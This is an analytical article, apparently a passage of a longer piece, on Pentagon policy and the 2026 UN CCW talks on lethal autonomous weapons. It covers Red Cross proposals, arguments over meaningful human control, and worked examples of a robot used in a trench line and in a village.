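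In 2023, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps to teach staff about the guidelines, had permission to hire ten people, but only three of the posts were filled in February 2026. The GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. It recommended that the Pentagon deal with the shortage and more clearly define the duties of the office that oversees AI. The Pentagon agreed, but had done neither by 22 October.

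### The argument over speed

In a January 2026 speech, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called it unacceptable that staffing and committee decisions take months or years. He predicted a race in military AI in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". According to Lee (2026), he told a Senate hearing that spring that the United States had to stay ahead because AI helps with targeting and many other tasks.

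Hegseth also wants large numbers of cheap robots that can defeat expensive weapons. In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes, and compared the new weapons to the longbows the English used to beat a larger French army at Agincourt in 1415. According to Vincent, the Pentagon plans to choose the first permanent commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command operating by 1 October.

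The case for fast approval is strongest where robots replace people in very dangerous jobs. If approving a safe enough breaching robot takes a year, engineers may have to clear minefields themselves in the meantime. Slow approval can also make a weapon less safe, because the enemy may change its decoys and jamming while officials study results from tests against the old ones.

However, the senior review explains little of this delay for most ground robots. Robots that carry supplies fall outside the directive, and those that fire only at targets a human has selected are exempt from the review. Abolishing the review would mainly reduce delays for robots that select their own targets, especially those that target people. The tests and legal reviews that apply more widely take time, but an army uses them to find out whether a robot is safe enough to send.

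Critics think the directive is already too permissive. Human Rights Watch called the 2023 version an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. In a joint assessment with the Harvard Human Rights Clinic, it warned that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop instead of controlling them. The experts who welcomed the 2023 flowchart had also observed that a clear route to approval helps developers. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval alone may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). That would also be a reason to examine semi-autonomous robots more closely, since they skip the senior review because a human selects their targets.

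Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine combat veteran, focused more on military risks in a letter to Hegseth on 12 June. He doubted that 90 days were enough to analyse how changes to the directive might endanger American troops, and warned of friendly fire and harm to civilians in allied countries. Gallego (2026) also asked whether adversaries might deliberately cause such incidents so that allies would restrict American access to their bases and airspace. An enemy could try this by placing a decoy armoured vehicle beside an allied village and waiting for a robot to attack it.

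An accident could also defeat the purpose of moving quickly. It could cause the kind of long setback that Kevin Fahey feared after the SWORDS robots went to Iraq, which would last far longer than any review.

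## The UN talks on autonomous weapons: how much human control to require

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that an expert group will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and that governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it legally binding.

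Governments disagree mainly about when a human must decide whether to use force. Some want a person to control each attack, while others would let a commander set limits beforehand and leave the weapon to operate within them.

### How the talks reached a two-year mandate

The first meetings were informal. In 2016 the members created a Group of Governmental Experts, which the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) describes as "open-ended", meaning any member can take part. The talks run by consensus, so any one of the 128 members can block a decision. Proposals have ranged from a treaty to no new measures, according to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

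In 2023 the members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The instrument could be a treaty or a non-binding declaration. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft called the rolling text and revised it over three years that included 30 days of formal meetings. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

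To get that consensus, the chair had to cut or soften parts of the draft. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. The chair also dropped a paragraph against states making or acquiring weapons that they could not use lawfully. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting on 3 September, the chair explains that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it implied a treaty, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already had.

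Governments gave their views on the report a week later, at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed subjects that were still missing, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission. Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

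Supporters of a treaty then tried to set a deadline. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a plan by seven countries for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee on the subject, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of those talks.

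The November decision kept Schialer's two years but dropped the commitment to a protocol. The conference's Swiss president called it a "significant step forward". In a statement, the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately (ICRC, 2026). Both reactions are understandable, because the experts now have to draft an instrument and not just list its elements, but a government that dislikes the result can still stop it from becoming binding.

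### What governments want

The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. It argues that "human control" is a new term that states interpret differently and that the law of war does not require it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It wants the group to explain existing rules in detail instead and list measures that help armies follow them. In September it praised the report's passages on control and human judgment, then asked for several more years, more sessions, and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also wants states to share how they apply the law, but only voluntarily.

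Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It holds that existing law fully covers these weapons, and that the weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Russia agrees that human control is important but wants each state to choose the form and methods of that control. Other governments would then have little basis for objecting to Russia's choice.

In a brief statement in September, China welcomed the report, supported further rules under the Convention, and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. China had been more specific in a 2022 working paper, which divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The unacceptable kind is lethal, works without human intervention throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have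 all five features to be unacceptable, as China appears to mean, any weapon with a working off switch would escape the ban, and few armies would want a robot without one.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group that wanted a treaty. Austria argues that humans must always remain in control and that differing national interpretations would undermine the law. Support has grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 agreed. In November 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

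Other governments fall between these camps. Switzerland wants a treaty but would accept a mix of binding and non-binding rules. India wants the discussions to continue without stigmatising new technology, and points out that countries face different threats. Türkiye joined the consensus in September but opposes using the group's work as the basis for a treaty.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as governments did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. No single country could then block them, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty and might stay out of this one too. South Africa wants a treaty but warns against moving the talks, because the CCW includes states with very different military capabilities.

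### The Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a special role in promoting the law of war, and its proposals are more precise than most governments' statements. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) endorsed the draft then under discussion as a starting point but asked for two additions.

One proposal would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It covers any weapon designed or used so that a person's presence, proximity or contact triggers it, and any weapon whose target profile represents people. A target profile is a description, such as a heat signature the size of a human body, that software compares with the weapon's sensor data.

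The other would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves however they are being used, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. Many other objects become lawful targets only through their use, location or intended purpose. The Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to normal service. Software that correctly listed the bus as a target in the morning might destroy it in the afternoon with civilians aboard.

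The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It is concerned about civilians and about wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers. It also warns that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire such weapons. Police may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, so a weapon that fires at anyone matching a description would probably violate human rights law.

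An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) from 18 December, advised states to restrict the targets of these weapons to "military objects". The July 2026 draft no longer included this restriction, and the changes the chair listed on 3 September did not restore it.

### Arguments for new limits

#### The gap in responsibility

The best-known argument about responsibility comes from *Killer Robots* (2007) by Robert Sparrow, who later wrote the study of surrender to robots. He argued that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. If a robot mistakes a farmer for a fighter and kills him, blaming the programmers may be unfair, because they may have warned the army of this risk and could not have foreseen everything a robot that learns from experience would do. The commander chose to send the robot, but the more it decides for itself,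 the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choices. Punishing the robot would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control them fully but cannot bear full responsibility themselves. He concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

Governments reply that the law can settle who is responsible. The December draft holds states and individuals accountable at all times because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The Stop Killer Robots campaign's *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed this wording but argued that people can be meaningfully responsible only for weapons they meaningfully control.

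The reply works better for states than for individuals. A state can owe compensation even if none of its soldiers committed a crime. Convicting a person of a war crime usually requires proof of what they intended or knew, and a commander who trusted a faulty robot may have intended nothing unlawful.

How serious the responsibility gap is depends on what the commander knew. A commander who sends a robot into a village knowing that half the people it flags are civilians deserves blame for the deaths. If the army tested the robot well, used it in an empty area and respected every limit, a death from a rare fault is like one from a shell with a faulty fuse, and the law already accepts that some such deaths are accidents. Sparrow's argument is strongest between these cases, when the commander had no good way to predict what the robot would do. Testing and narrow missions would make such cases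 rarer.

#### Human dignity

Some critics would object even to a robot that never made a mistake. In a 2013 report to the UN, Christof Heyns, then its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, questioned whether machines should ever have the power of life and death over people. The objection is that anyone who decides to kill should at least be able to understand what a human life is worth, while a robot only matches measurements of a person to a profile. In August 2026, the UN secretary-general and the Red Cross president warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

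Critics of the dignity argument usually reply that war offers little dignity anyway. A shell can't understand the value of life any more than a robot can, and a soldier may kill out of hatred. Many people would prefer an accurate machine to a vengeful human. Defenders answer that a person at least chose to fire the shell at that place and time, whereas nobody may have considered the particular people a robot finds hours later.

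The disagreement is over whether it matters how someone decides to kill, apart from how many people die. If it does, the objection holds even if robots have better sensors or obey the law more often than soldiers. The argument applies only to attacks on people, so it supports the Red Cross's proposed ban but gives no reason to stop a robot from shooting down an uncrewed drone.

#### Unpredictability

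The July 2026 draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Under the draft, systems should also be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The Red Cross considers these provisions essential because a commander who cannot foresee an attack's effects cannot judge whether they would be lawful.

Soldiers are unpredictable too, and an army can test a robot far more often than it can test a recruit in combat. But robots with the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas soldiers' mistakes tend to vary. If an update caused 200 robots to mistake long-handled spades for rifles, any of them that met a farmer carrying a spade might shoot before anyone noticed the pattern. Perhaps the only close equivalent in a human army is an unlawful order that everyone obeys.

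#### Making war easier to start

Heyns also warned that governments might go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. Voters and parliaments may tolerate a war for longer when machines fight it, even if civilians in the other country die.

Missiles and remotely controlled drones raise the same concern, and the proposals in Geneva would not restrict remotely controlled robots. Cheap robots can also help a country defend itself, as they have in Ukraine, and so might discourage an attack. Autonomy mainly increases the possible scale of a war, because the number of trained operators no longer limits how many robots can fight at once. An autonomous robot could also start a conflict by accident, for example by firing at a patrol that had strayed across a border. There is too little experience to show whether autonomy would make wars more common, so this argument supports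 caution more strongly than it supports any particular rule.

### Arguments against new limits

#### Existing law is enough

The claim that existing law suffices is partly correct. The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks and attacks on people who have surrendered, whatever the weapon. A treaty that only repeated these rules would add little, and Türkiye fears that new wording could make states' existing obligations less clear.

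However, the law does not specify how long before an attack a human may make the required judgements. Its drafters assumed that whoever planned or carried out an attack would be a person who could still think about it. The United States itself has asked the group for further work on how existing rules apply to these weapons, which suggests that the answer is not obvious. States could clarify the rules without a treaty, but a non-binding explanation would leave each state free to adopt the reading that suited its own weapons, creating the patchwork that Austria wants to avoid.

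The Red Cross acknowledges that a ban on using autonomous weapons to target people would go beyond existing law. Governments have never had to prove that every use of a weapon would be unlawful before banning it. They banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used them widely.

#### Restraint helps rivals

Countries that obey a treaty could be at a disadvantage against one that cheats. Jamming makes this concern serious. If one side's robots must stop firing when they lose their link and the other side's can continue, jamming will stop only the first side's robots from firing.

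Cheating would also be hard to detect. An army could turn a remotely controlled robot into an autonomous one by changing its software, and an inspector looking at the vehicle would see no difference. The December draft asked states to investigate incidents through their own mechanisms, which would not reassure a rival.

The size of the disadvantage depends on what a treaty forbids. Under the Red Cross proposals, a robot without a link could still attack tanks and shoot down drones, so the army would lose only the ability to fire at people in those conditions. Unlimited competition also makes each side's robots a threat to the other's civilians, and the enemy may capture and copy them. These points weaken the argument, but violations would still be hard to detect.

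### Meaningful human control and its alternatives

The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It means that people understand and influence each use of force enough to be responsible for what happens. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is technically in the loop but does not meet this standard.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more exact definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people using it. If a commander orders an attack on a farmhouse because a machine-gun crew is firing from it, the robot should stop once the crew has left. Their "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both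 what it can do and their own responsibility for it. A robot fails this condition if nobody who sends it out knows that it mistakes spades for rifles.

Neither condition requires a human to approve every shot, but some campaigners want a person to check each target. Two governments could therefore both support meaningful human control and mean different things by it. The American complaint about the term is justified to that extent, but the American alternative, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is at least as flexible.

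The Geneva drafts no longer use the word "meaningful". The December text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and delegates describe the September report as requiring control and human judgment. Italy notes that people may exercise these directly or indirectly. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a discussion at the September session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

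| Standard | Supporters | When must a person decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, strict reading | Some campaigners | Before each attack |
| Meaningful human control, looser reading | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Possibly beforehand, if the robot still responds to the commander's reasons |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | December 2025 draft | Depends on the place and mission |
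| Appropriate levels of human judgment | United States | Possibly when planning the mission |

The UN transcript of the 4 September meeting shows how differently governments can read the same report. Türkiye stated for the record that the report's references to control and judgment do not require "constant direct human control" and create no new legal standard. Austria had accepted the report while insisting that humans must always remain in control.

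### What the limits would mean in practice

Practical measures may matter more than the choice of phrase. The December draft advised states to limit the types of targets, the duration and area of a mission, and the number of attacks that a weapon may carry out by itself, but it gave no figures. It used "should" for these measures, while it prohibited some uses outright. States disagree about how much of this detail survived in the September report. Panama regretted that the report lacked guidance on applying human judgment and control, while Italy said that it contained concrete measures for doing so.

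Limiting duration helps because a commander's knowledge goes out of date. Suppose one civilian enters a robot's sector every ten days on average, at random times. The chance that at least one enters during a mission of t days is

1 − e^(−t/10)

This probability is about 2.5% for a six-hour mission and about 99% for 45 days, the length of time the Droid reportedly held its crossroads. A commander who finds the sector empty in the morning therefore has good reason to think it will still be empty that afternoon, but not a month later.

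The size of the area has a similar effect. Doubling the radius within which a robot may fire quadruples the area and, if people are evenly spread, the number of people it could misidentify.

A limit on the number of attacks caps the harm from a shared fault, though it does not make any single attack more accurate. If each of the 200 robots with the faulty update may attack three times before a person checks it, they can carry out at most 600 attacks. Without a limit, they could continue until they ran out of ammunition or someone stopped them.

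An operator's ability to intervene depends on the radio link. The December draft called for weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" weapons that can deactivate or destroy themselves. Because of "and/or", a robot that shuts itself down on a timer might comply even if nobody could contact it. A six-hour timer would limit the length of the mission, but it could not stop an attack in the second hour if a family appeared on the road. A strict reading of meaningful human control would require the gun to lock as soon as the link failed.

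The same draft asked states to prevent weapons from significantly changing their own missions through real-time learning. Under this limit, a robot could still learn that tall grass is easy to drive through, but it should not learn a new description of an enemy soldier. France lists this limit among the subjects missing from the final report.

### One robot in a trench line and a village

A tracked robot might carry a machine gun and an anti-tank missile launcher, and have software that can find and attack targets without an operator. One army might send such a robot to watch an enemy trench line that civilians left months ago, while another might send one into a village where 300 people still live among enemy troops.

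The robot counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system in both places. The September report applies the term to any combination of weapons and technology that can find, choose and lethally attack a target without its operator stepping in. In den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what the system can do, not on what its designers intended. The robot would therefore seem to count even when an operator approves every shot. Much as under the American directive, it would fall outside the definition if it could attack only targets, or a specific group of targets, that people had chosen.

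It is harder to decide which components count as part of the weapon. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, whereas the new wording covers components "operating together". If a drone finds a tank and sends the tank's position to the robot, the drone may be part of the weapon, and lawyers might then have to review the drone's software too.

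The table compares how three texts would treat attacks that the robot carries out without human approval:

| Target | Red Cross proposals | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers in the trench | No | Advises against, since soldiers are not "objects" | Possibly, within tight limits |
| Tanks near the trench | Yes, within limits | Yes, within limits | Yes, within limits |
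| Armed people in the village | No | Advises against | Very hard to justify |
| A village house with a machine gun inside | No, because it is military only by use | Possibly | Possibly, but hard to justify |
| Tanks in the village | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

The texts differ most on attacking soldiers in the trench. Nearly everyone there is a combatant, so a government could argue that the robot's effects are predictable and that its commander exercised judgment by choosing the place and a short mission. The Red Cross would still prohibit the attack because some of the soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender. Evacuating civilians does not protect those soldiers. Under the looser reading of meaningful human control, permission to attack would depend on whether the robot could recognise such soldiers and stop.

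In the village, all three texts make it difficult or impossible to let the robot fire at people, because a rifle alone does not prove that someone is a fighter. The house is a clearer target while the machine gun is firing, but a family may be inside. The house also becomes civilian again once the soldiers leave, like the Red Cross's bus.

Tanks are easier to recognise, but the setting still matters. If the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank, and 300 civilian vehicles pass through the village each day, it will make about nine mistakes in 30 days. At the evacuated trench line it would make none, because no civilian vehicles pass. Even a real tank in the village may be standing beside a house full of people. The two additions that the Red Cross proposed in August would not rule out attacking it, although the existing rules on proportionality might. In its 2021 position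 on autonomous weapons, the Red Cross also suggested limiting their use to places without civilians, which would exclude the village.

If an operator examines and approves each target, the robot could lawfully work in either the trench or the village, but the operator would need much more time and a wider view in the village. A strict standard that required only approval would be the same in both places, while a context-appropriate one could require a drone overhead or a second source of information in the village.

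The positions also differ on self-defence. Suppose the link has failed and a soldier runs out of the trench towards the robot with an explosive charge. Türkiye reads the September report as allowing autonomous functions that a human has authorised in advance, including self-protection, so the robot might fire. The Red Cross ban would forbid this because the person's approach triggers the weapon. The army would then probably lose the robot and the cover its gun gave nearby soldiers. In the village, however, a robot allowed to fire in self-defence might shoot a child who ran towards it.
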